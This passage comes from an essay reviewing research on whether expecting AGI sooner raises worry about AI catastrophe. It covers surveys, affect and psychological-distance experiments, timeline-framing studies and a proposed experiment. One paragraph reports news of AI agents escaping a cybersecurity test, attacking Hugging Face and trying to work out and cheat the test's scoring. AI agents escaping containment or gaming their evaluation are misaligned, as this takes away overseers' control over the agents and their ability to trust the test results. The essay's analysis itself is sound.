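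A panel also has to be large. A study of 49 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.4, while a study of 264 people has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.17. The effect of one belief on the other months later is likely to be weaker than the Summit's correlation of −0.25, which was between answers given at the same time.

### News that changes both beliefs

The hardest problem for a panel survey is an event between two waves that changes people's beliefs about both AGI timing and catastrophe risk. The launch of ChatGPT may have done this among the American public. The events of summer 2026 could do the same among the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists, who answered the catastrophe questions before those events.

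In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to cheat it. A reader of this news could reasonably conclude that AI is both harder to control and more capable than she had thought. If her risk estimate rose and her AGI date moved closer, the incident could have caused both changes without either causing the other.

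Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI released its Astra model in September and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested the age of AGI might be starting. Days later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. A colleague who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

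Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Statements like this combine a view about how dangerous AI is with a view about when the danger will arrive. As with Ana and Ben's estimates for 2100, an estimate of near-term risk can rise just because powerful AI seems closer. To detect this, the panel would also need to include a question about the risk if AGI arrives.

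The order of events might help a little. The July attack was mostly news about safety, while the September release was mostly about ability. If panellists' worry had risen by late August but their forecast dates didn't change until September, expecting AGI sooner couldn't have caused that first rise. But the institute would need to have asked both questions in August, and the attack also showed what the agents could do.

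## Whether worry makes AGI seem nearer

Fear of AI could make a person expect AGI sooner. The argument has three steps: AI evokes dread, dread makes harm from AI seem more likely, and the feared event then seems closer in time. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to the second and third steps, but those described here used hazards such as nuclear power and events such as a visit to the dentist.

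Most American adults in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey worried little or not at all about AI, so worry can't do much to change when they expect AGI. It could matter more among AI safety specialists, whose work involves thinking about extinction.

### From dread to judged risk

Governments would soon ban a dangerous technology that did nobody any good, so the riskier technologies in common use should, if anything, be more useful. But people tend to rate the technologies they consider riskier as less useful. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that both ratings come from a single feeling. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, rates it as dangerous and not very useful without assessing the risk and the benefit separately.

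In their first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 technologies and activities, such as cars, pesticides and surfing, for risk and for benefit. Of these students, 28 had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The researchers expected people in a hurry to analyse less and rely more on their feelings. For each item, they calculated the correlation between risk and benefit across the students. It averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. The result was less clear when they calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out two extreme ones. Those averaged −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

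The second study gave people information instead of putting them under time pressure. More than 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each student's paragraphs all described either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. A paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention any benefits.

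These averages include many failures. The paragraphs changed the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same overall pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. They also point out that neither the original study nor their replication shows that feelings were responsible. A student who reads that federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant might reason, not very carefully but without any dread, that the industry is well run and therefore produces plenty of electricity.

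Studies of mood show the effect of feelings more clearly, because the feeling comes from something unrelated to the hazard. Johnson and Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. The report raised their estimates for many kinds of harm, whether or not the harm resembled the one in the story, while a happy story lowered them. If AI works the same way, a man whose brother has just died in a car crash might give a higher chance of AI catastrophe that week, despite having learned nothing about AI.

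The kind of unpleasant feeling may matter too. Lerner and Keltner argued in 2001 that fearful people judge risks pessimistically and angry people judge them optimistically. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) repeated three of their experiments with 780 Americans, measuring how prone people were to each emotion. The theory held for optimism about risks in general and about positive or ambiguous events, but not about negative events. An AI catastrophe is a negative event, so the study gives poor support for the second step. The study also added hope, and the results did not fit the theory's predictions.

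Another finding about feelings and risk has replicated less well. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications, covers the claim that people prefer emotionally attractive options more when they are uncertain. In the one replication it lists, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

### From judged risk to a date

Even if dread makes an AI catastrophe seem more likely, a person's timeline need not change. Suppose a teacher gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and thinks that if it does, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe soon afterwards. Her chance of catastrophe by about 2060 is then 5%. She watches a frightening documentary, and 8% now feels about right. She can make her answers consistent in two ways:

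0.50 × 0.16 = 0.08

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

On the first line, she has decided that AGI is more dangerous but hasn't changed her timeline. On the second, she has decided that AGI is more likely to arrive by 2060 but thinks it no more dangerous than before. The experiments on the affect heuristic don't show which of these changes people would make, because participants rated hazards that already existed, such as food preservatives, and didn't have to forecast when a hazard would arrive.

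The affect heuristic could even make AGI seem further away. In the experiments, people who came to see a technology as riskier also tended to see it as less beneficial. An illustrator who hates image generators may think they are a menace and also that they work badly. If her dislike lowers her opinion of what AI can do, she will expect AGI later than she otherwise would. But benefit and ability are different, and a person can dread a weapon precisely because it works so well. Researchers would need an experiment that measured people's opinion of AI's abilities to find out whether dread raises or lowers it.

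### From dread to felt distance

Dread could also make an event feel nearer without making harm seem more likely. *Feeling Close* (Van Boven, Kane and colleagues, 2010) reports six experiments on whether strong emotions make events feel nearer. In one, 63 students described their last or next visit to the dentist, either with feeling or in a detached way. Students who wrote with feeling about a future visit rated its distance at 4.86 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.84 for those who wrote with detachment.

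Another experiment used real nerves. The researchers told 50 students that some of them would soon dance alone, in front of the others, to "Whip It" by the band Devo. The students chosen to dance rated the event as closer than the students who would only watch, with averages of 3.64 and 4.88 on a ten-point scale. They also reported stronger negative emotions, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. (The researchers then let everyone off.)

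In a smaller version, 24 students listened to whale songs while waiting to dance. Among those told that the songs had no effect on mental performance, the more nervous students felt that the dancing was closer (r = −0.82). The link disappeared among those told that the songs could cause anxiety and fear, who could blame the songs for their nerves. This suggests that people use a feeling as a clue to how near an event is, unless they think the feeling comes from somewhere else.

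But the dancers and the watchers gave similar estimates of how many minutes were left. Dread changed how close the dancing felt, but not these estimates. Similarly, someone can say that an exam feels like tomorrow while knowing it is three weeks away.

This is the largest gap in the argument. A timeline is a forecast of a date, and the one experiment here that measured something similar found no effect on it. But the test wasn't demanding, because the students had heard at the start that the dancing would begin in 15 minutes, which left them little room to be wrong. AGI has no timetable, so a person who feels that it is close, and has nothing else to go on, may well base a forecast on that feeling.

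If dread changes only how far away AGI feels, its effect on survey answers will depend on how the question about timing is worded. Dread might not affect answers to a question that asks for a year. It is more likely to affect responses to Severin Field's statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". A frightened person who expects AGI in 2060 may reject that statement because 2060 doesn't feel far away.

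The experiments also need replicating with more people, since the largest had 84 participants. Larger replications have mostly failed for construal level theory, a related account of psychological distance. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a psychology conference, describes an attempt to repeat 20 published studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, in which 19 of the replications failed. The new samples totalled 6,513 people, so the original studies averaged about 130 participants, more than any of the six on emotion. Van Boven and colleagues' effect doesn't depend on construal level theory, since describing an event with feeling did not make people think of it more abstractly or more concretely, but small experiments can mislead in any field.

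### Wishful thinking and enthusiasm

If people tend to believe what they would like to be true (wishful thinking), worry should make AGI seem further away, the opposite of what the dread argument predicts. A father who is terrified of AGI might settle on 2100 because he wants his children to have full lives before it arrives. *The tripartite foundations of temporal psychological distance* (Van Boven and Caruso, 2015) proposes that people's goals help shape how close events seem. Earlier studies had found, for example, that people feel more remote from past selves they aren't proud of.

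One of the six experiments tested whether people push dreaded events away. Each of the 84 students named an event in the next three months that they were either dreading or looking forward to, and described it with or without feeling. These are the average ratings of how distant the event felt, on a nine-point scale:

| | Detached description | Emotional description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded event | 5.11 | 3.87 | −1.24 |
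| Welcome event | 6.73 | 5.47 | −1.26 |

Emotion made both kinds of event feel closer by almost the same amount. Wishful thinking should have made the dreaded events feel farther away, or at least brought them closer by less. But the experiment had only about 21 students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and it again measured felt distance. Hope could also influence AGI forecasts more than it influences how near an exam feels, because no one can look up when AGI will arrive.

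If any strong feeling brings AGI closer, then enthusiasts should give early dates as well as frightened people, and the indifferent should give the latest dates. Plotted as the chance of AGI by some fixed year, from the most frightened people on the left to the most excited on the right, the answers would form a U. An invented sample of five people shows what a correlation would make of this, compared with the two other accounts:

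| Feeling about AGI | Only dread brings it closer | Wishful thinking | Any strong feeling brings it closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrified | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 |
| Uneasy | 2040 | 2045 | 2040 |
| Indifferent | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Hopeful | 2050 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Thrilled | 2050 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Correlation of date with dread | −0.88 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

The correlations use a dread score that runs from 5 for the terrified person to 1 for the thrilled one. In the last column, the correlation is zero even though feelings completely determine when each person expects AGI.

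Most surveys make this worse by measuring only worry. The indifferent, hopeful and thrilled people would probably all tick "not at all worried". If those three score 1, the uneasy person 3 and the terrified person 5, the correlation in the last column becomes −0.47. The same five people with the same dates now appear to confirm the usual assumption about worry and short timelines, because the scale doesn't measure excitement.

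Asking about excitement separately solves this. An analyst can then score each person's overall feeling from −2 (dread) to +2 (excitement) and fit

date = a + b × feeling + c × feeling² + error.

If c is negative, people at both extremes give earlier dates than people in the middle. The Swedish optimists and the AI researchers who look forward to AGI would then be informative, instead of just weakening the correlation.

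Finding a U-shape still wouldn't show that strong feelings about AGI make people expect it sooner. Somebody who expects AGI in 2029 has good reason to feel strongly about it, whether positively or negatively, whereas somebody who expects it in 2120 has less reason to care. The same curve would therefore appear if people's expected dates caused their feelings.

### What else could produce the correlation

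A third belief or experience could make people both expect AGI sooner and fear it more. If this third factor correlates at a with the date people expect and at b with their risk estimate, and neither the date nor the estimate affects the other, then the date and the estimate will correlate at about a × b.

The belief that current methods are enough for AGI could lead people both to expect it sooner and to worry more. A programmer who thinks bigger versions of today's models will become AGI will expect it sooner. She may also consider it more dangerous, because developers train these models without fully understanding how they work. Field's safety researchers seemed to fit this pattern. Suppose this belief has a correlation of −0.6 with the expected date and 0.4 with the risk estimate. Even if nobody became more afraid because AGI was near, the date and the risk estimate would then have a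 correlation of −0.24, the product of those two figures, which is almost the same as the −0.25 among the Summit's attendees.

To check for this, an analyst can ask about methods as well and calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly date and risk go together among people who agree about methods:

r(date, risk given methods) = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

With the figures above, the partial correlation is −0.01. If it stayed close to −0.25, beliefs about methods could not be the main explanation. The check is less reliable when people answer the question about methods carelessly, because controlling for noisy answers removes only part of the influence of those beliefs.

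Even a high partial correlation could still be due to another third factor. Exposure to AI news is a likely one, since the same readers see reports of AI solving hard problems and of AI deceiving its users. As the Bryson Gillette poll suggested, people who know more about current AI may both expect powerful AI and fear it.

Worry can also reasonably shorten people's timelines by leading them to read more news about AI. Someone who has become frightened of AI may start reading about it every evening, learn that progress has beaten most forecasts, and change her date for AGI from 2060 to 2040. This is reverse causation, because her worry caused the change, but she changed her date because of evidence she found, not because she treated her fear as a forecast. A survey that followed her over several months and recorded her reading could separate these two explanations. The evidence is the more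 likely cause if she changes her date only after she starts reading more, while the fear itself is more likely if she changes it as soon as she is frightened.

People can also pick up both beliefs from their colleagues, as the Summit's attendees may have done. Comparing colleagues within the same group or following people who change jobs would remove most of this influence. If someone joins a less worried group and both beliefs drift towards those of the new colleagues, the group probably explains more of the change than any link between the beliefs does. This isn't proof, because people who are already changing their minds may look for a new job.

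These influences can add to one another. Someone who thinks current methods suffice is more likely to read about AI and to have friends who work on it. An analyst who adjusts for only one of the three will still find some correlation that the other two produce.

### Telling the accounts apart

Experiments that change one belief or feeling at a time could separate these accounts, because each predicts a different set of results:

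| Account | Researchers raise fear, with no new information | Researchers raise enthusiasm, with no new information | Researchers make people expect AGI sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread makes AGI seem nearer | Earlier dates | No change in dates | No change in worry |
| Wishful thinking | Later dates | Earlier dates | No change in worry |
| Any strong feeling makes AGI seem nearer | Earlier dates | Earlier dates | No change in worry |
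| Expecting AGI sooner causes worry | No change in dates | No change in dates | More worry |
| A third factor causes both | No change in dates | No change in dates | No change in worry |

If more than one account is true, the results will be a mixture.

Raising fear without giving information is difficult. A film in which an AI system kills a family also shows an AI system that can plan, lie and unlock doors, and viewers may expect AGI sooner because they have just watched something like it. The comparison films would need to show the same abilities. In one, the system could use them to save the family from a fire, and in another, to do an ordinary chore. Afterwards, the researchers would ask every viewer what year they expect AGI to arrive and, separately, how close it feels. If the frightening film changes only how close AGI feels, the result would be like the one for the dance.

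Each of the two films would also need about 700 viewers. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-year difference between the groups' average predicted dates for AGI, if individual predictions have a standard deviation of 20 years.

The researchers should also compare how spread out the dates are, because fear could affect people's forecasts without changing the average. Some frightened viewers might feel that AGI is nearly here, while others comfort themselves by thinking it is a century away. These reactions would cancel out in the average, but the dates would be more spread out than among people who watched the garage.

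## Experiments that change the date people are told

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment that comes closest to directly testing whether an earlier date for AGI raises worry. They asked about losing jobs, and there seems to be no published experiment of this kind on catastrophe.

### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace people in many jobs, from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group, the control, got no timeline.

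Afterwards, participants estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on policies such as universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three texts did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not change policy views. Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* had already reported in 2022 that the threat of automation does not change people's policy preferences, so the dates people were told may have little to do with why their policy views stayed the same.

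*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that of the dates tested, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That contradicts the first result and doesn't fit the paper's abstract, so the abstract is the better source.

Only the text with the most distant date, 2060, produced a statistically significant increase in worry. UC Merced suggests that readers may have found 2060 more credible than a claim that AI was about to take their jobs, but the difference between the texts could also be due to chance. If all three texts really raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations, each would have only a 55% chance of producing a statistically significant difference from the control group, with about 610 people in each group. Three equally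 worrying texts could easily give one significant result and two that fall short. Pooling the readers of all three texts raises the chance to about 73%, which may be why the pooled effect was significant.

The pooled effect also can't be attributed to dates, because the control group, unlike the others, hadn't read that AI might replace nurses and teachers. That alone could explain why it was less concerned. The fairest test of the date is to compare people who read different dates in otherwise similar texts. Those who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off. The margin of error for two groups of this size is about ±0.11 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a small effect of the date, but probably not a large one.

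### Why worry about jobs may not move

A 58-year-old payroll clerk who planned in 2024 to retire at 66 had good reason to care when AI might take her job. If it did so in 2026, she would lose six years of pay, but by 2060 she would be 94 and already retired. A late date is less reassuring about extinction, which might still kill her grandchildren in 2060. So if the date people are told doesn't affect even their worry about jobs, it is reasonable to lower our expectation that it affects their worry about catastrophe.

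But people may have firmer opinions about their own jobs than about extinction. The clerk knows what her job involves, including the parts no one has written down, and may trust that knowledge over any expert's forecast. She has no comparable knowledge of whether people could keep control of a superhuman AI, so a text about that might affect her more.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI risk with 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The test compared themes, not dates, and mobilising people is different from worrying them. Still, it suggests that results for one kind of AI risk are a poor guide to another.

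A bigger problem is that Menon and Zhang's readers may not have believed the dates. Researchers control the date in the text, but worry presumably depends on the date readers believe after reading it. According to UC Merced, the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change people's views on when job losses would happen. For example, a school cook might read in March 2024 that AI could replace workers like her by 2026. If she sees no robots in her kitchen and still thinks her job is safe until the 2040s, her worry would not change.

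Other readers may have learned nothing new because they already expected AI that soon. The median American in the 2023 AIMS survey thought AGI was two years away. A text giving 2026 would confirm that estimate, while one giving 2060 would push it back by decades. So even readers who trusted the texts completely would have changed their estimates by very different amounts, and some in opposite directions.

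The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of reading a forecast than about the effect of believing it.

### Allowing for what people believe

If researchers ask for the believed date, they can correct for a text that only partly persuades people. They divide the difference in worry between two groups by the difference in believed date:

effect of one year = (worry_early − worry_late) / (date_early − date_late).

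Suppose 1,000 people read that AGI will arrive in 2030, and another 1,000 read that it will arrive in 2060. Afterwards, the first group expects it in 2038 on average and the second in 2044. Their average worry about catastrophe, on a ten-point scale, is 5.3 and 5.0. The calculation is

(5.3 − 5.0) / (2038 − 2044) = 0.3 / −6 = −0.05.

Each year of delay lowers worry by 0.05 points. If the effect is the same at every date, someone who moves her own forecast from 2060 to 2032 will become 1.4 points more worried. An analyst who divided by the 30 years between the dates people were told would get 0.01 points per year, a fifth of the correct figure, and might conclude that timelines hardly affect worry.

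When people guess their dates carelessly, the correlations in ordinary surveys shrink. The errors in these guesses mostly cancel out in group averages, so they make the ratio less precise without pushing it towards zero.

Dividing by the change in belief becomes useless, though, when the texts barely change anyone's mind. If individual worry ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference of 0.3 has a margin of error of about ±0.22. Dividing that by a six-year gap in belief gives a tolerable margin of about ±0.04 points per year. With a one-year gap, the margin is ±0.22 per year, more than four times the effect the researchers are looking for. The true gap could also be zero, because if individual dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, the one-year gap has a margin of error of ±1.75 years. Since Menon and Zhang's texts barely changed when people expected job losses,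 dividing by the change would probably not rescue their result.

The ratio also assumes that the text affects worry only through the believed date. But a text about AGI in 2030 may sound more urgent than one about 2060. If the urgent tone produced 0.2 of the 0.3 points in the example, the date produced only 0.1, and its real effect is about 0.017 points per year. Changing only the year in the text helps, but an early year can still affect worry in other ways, because readers may infer that today's AI is more capable than they had thought or that experts are alarmed.

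Participants may also repeat the number they have just read. If they read "2030" and have to give a year a minute later, many will type something close to it without having changed their minds. The groups might then report dates 25 years apart when their beliefs differ by only six years, which would make the ratio about a quarter of its true value.

The strangest failure happens when a text pushes some people the wrong way. Someone who has heard too many confident predictions might read "2030", decide that the experts are selling something, and start to expect AGI later than before. An invented sample shows what this can do:

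| | Share of readers | Change in believed date | Change in worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting readers | 60% | 10 years earlier | +0.2 |
| Suspicious readers | 40% | 10 years later | −0.8 |
| Everyone | 100% | 2 years earlier | −0.2 |

Both kinds of reader worry more when they expect AGI sooner. But on average the text made people expect AGI two years sooner and worry less, so the ratio of these two changes wrongly implies that expecting AGI sooner reduces worry. Asking people for their date before and after they read the text would show how many moved it later.

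Even without these problems, the ratio applies only to the people whose dates the text changed, who will mostly be people with no firm view. An AI safety researcher who has thought about timelines for ten years won't change her forecast because of a paragraph in an online survey, so the result can't show how her worry would change if something did persuade her.

### Experiments that change the risk

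There is better evidence that reading about AI can change how people judge the risk of catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

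The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. But the headlines on existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31 points, a proportionally smaller increase that was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

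The same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and wasn't significant after correction. Some of the headlines' effect may therefore come from making people more suspicious of AI in general.

Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger that people read about and did not compare dates. Their results are still relevant to timing because they show that reading can change people's judgments about AI catastrophe. If a text changed when people expected AGI but had no effect on those judgments, researchers couldn't explain the result by claiming that reading never affects such judgments.

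But their questions would need changing first. The capability question asked people to rate how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that it mixed up a disaster's likelihood with its severity. They added a separate question on likelihood, but it asked about "the next ten years". That deadline alone would raise the answers of people who came to expect AGI sooner. None of the three main outcomes measured worry as a feeling.

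Smaller studies have also tried to change people's risk estimates. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes ten surveys, each with 50 participants, who gave their estimates before and after seeing a media item about AI risk. The share whose estimated risk of human extinction rose was between 26% and 64%, depending on the item. The researchers counted any rise as an effect and any fall as no change. But if half the participants had randomly given a slightly different number the second time, about a quarter of all participants would have given a higher one, so the least effective items may have had no effect.

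At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience answered questions before and after a 13-minute talk and a 35-minute conversation. Everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't show how a different date would have affected their answers. Field's reading experiment couldn't isolate the effect of a date either.

### Making climate change feel near

Climate researchers have spent much longer trying to make a distant threat feel close. They began with correlations like those in the AI surveys. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it.

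*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of changing people's views in an experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was designed to make climate change feel close. Participants read that it was already affecting every region of the world, and then about two recent disasters near them. For Americans, these were the 2021 heat wave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants then chose from a list the areas of life that climate change affects, and learned that it affects all of them. Finally, they described what it would do to their family and community, imagining it happening that day. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

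Participants then rated the accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", from 0 to 100. The exercise on nearness raised the average rating by 2.3 points (94% credible interval 1.6 to 2.9), the largest effect on belief of the 11 interventions. The effect is small, but the average rating without any intervention was already 85.7, which left little room for an increase. The effect was larger among people who started out uncertain.

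These ratings measure belief in a threat and in the need to respond to it, and someone can rate all four statements 100 without feeling worried. The exercise also didn't tell anyone that climate change would arrive earlier than they thought. It combined several kinds of closeness with new information and a writing task, and any of them could have produced the 2.3-point difference.

The results for action were worse. Participants could plant up to eight real trees, one for each page of numbers on which they picked out certain ones. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and the exercise on nearness appeared to reduce it. Fatigue may explain most of that reduction, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. Vlasceanu and colleagues also consider the more worrying possibility that people who had just pictured the damage thought planting a few trees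 was pointless.

A gloomy text about the consequences of climate change had a larger effect on a less demanding outcome, raising the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points. It also appeared to reduce tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change.

Reviewers disagree about how much to expect from making climate change seem closer. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) argue in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. They find that people who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer doesn't reliably increase action. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* takes the 63-country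 study as evidence that such messages are still promising. That study helps reconcile the two positions, because it found a small effect on belief but did not find the hoped-for effect on effortful action.

Some of this probably applies to AI. People who feel that a threat is near may worry more about it, but trying to make others see it as near may do little to raise their concern. Researchers also need to know what participants believed beforehand, because a message can't make a threat seem closer to someone who already thinks it has arrived.

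The ceiling probably doesn't apply to worry about AI. Only about half of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction, which leaves far more room for an effect than a rating of 85.7 out of 100 does. Many people also have no settled opinion about AGI, so reading a text might change their answers more easily, though perhaps not for long.

Messages about climate change and AGI also differ in the evidence they can use. Vlasceanu and colleagues could remind a Texan of a hurricane that had flooded her street. Nobody can point to a past human extinction, so a text about AGI has to rely on a forecast, and its effect depends on whether readers trust the forecaster. However, people can name a year when they expect AGI, while climate change has no single arrival date. Researchers can therefore measure the believed date and use the ratio.

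One climate experiment shows how to change timing while keeping nearly everything else the same. In *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, participants saw 14 pairs of photographs, each with a pristine landscape and a damaged one. Half the participants saw the pairs labeled "past" and "present", and the other half saw the same pairs labeled "present" and "future". The researchers also asked how certain participants were that the changes had happened or would happen, because future damage is less certain as well as further away. Similarly, a reader told that AGI will arrive in 2070 may worry less because 2070 is far off, or because she thinks such a distant forecast is probably wrong.

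### The missing experiment

To test whether expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more about catastrophe, researchers would need to vary both the date people read and how much they trust its source. They could use three dates, such as 2030, 2045 and 2070, and two sources, such as a panel of forecasters with a good record and an anonymous commentator. Each participant would read one of the six combinations. Every version would define AGI and give the forecast in the same neutral words, without mentioning danger.

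Another group would read the text with no date, which would separate the effect of the date from the effect of reading about AGI. An eighth group would read something unrelated. Forecasters disagree so much that the researchers could probably find a real forecast for every combination.

Varying the source provides a check on the ratio. People should change their own dates more when they trust the forecaster. If the believed date is what affects worry, the gap in worry should grow by the same proportion. The results might look like this:

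| Source | Average believed date after reading 2030 | Average believed date after reading 2070 | Worry after reading 2030 | Worry after reading 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel | 2036 | 2048 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Anonymous commentator | 2041 | 2045 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The panel creates three times as large a gap as the commentator in both believed dates and worry, so the ratio of the worry gap to the date gap is −0.05 for both sources. If the commentator's readers had also differed by 0.6 points of worry, their ratio would have been −0.15, and something other than the believed date would probably have been frightening them. A trusted source might make people worry more about AI in general, but this would affect readers of both dates and so largely cancel out of the comparison.

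The main outcome would be how worried participants say they are that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Participants would also estimate the probability of this, for which the study could use Kestin and Soares's wording, which has no deadline. They would give a further estimate of the probability if AGI is built. Participants could also rate their worry about job loss, which Menon and Zhang studied, to show whether dates affect the two worries differently.

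Participants would name the year by which they see a 50% chance of AGI, or answer "never", both a week or two before reading the text and again afterwards. Their first answers would show whether 2045 is earlier or later than they expected, and the second would reveal whether any suspicious readers had moved their dates away from the one in the text. They would also rate how close AGI feels and how certain they are that it will come. Half the participants would answer the question on worry before the one on dates, in case naming a year is itself alarming. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether they had changed their minds or had just repeated the date they had read.

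If worry ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, each group would need about 1,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two gaps in the table (0.6 and 0.2). Eight groups of that size would total 9,600 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi surveyed across their three experiments.

Before paying for that many participants, the researchers should test whether their texts change when people expect AGI. A pilot with about 250 people per group could detect a five-year difference in expected dates. If the texts don't shift those dates, the researchers should rewrite them, because a full study using them would repeat the main weakness of the 2024 experiment. If the texts do shift the dates and worry still doesn't change in the full study, that would be much stronger evidence against the usual assumption than any result so far.
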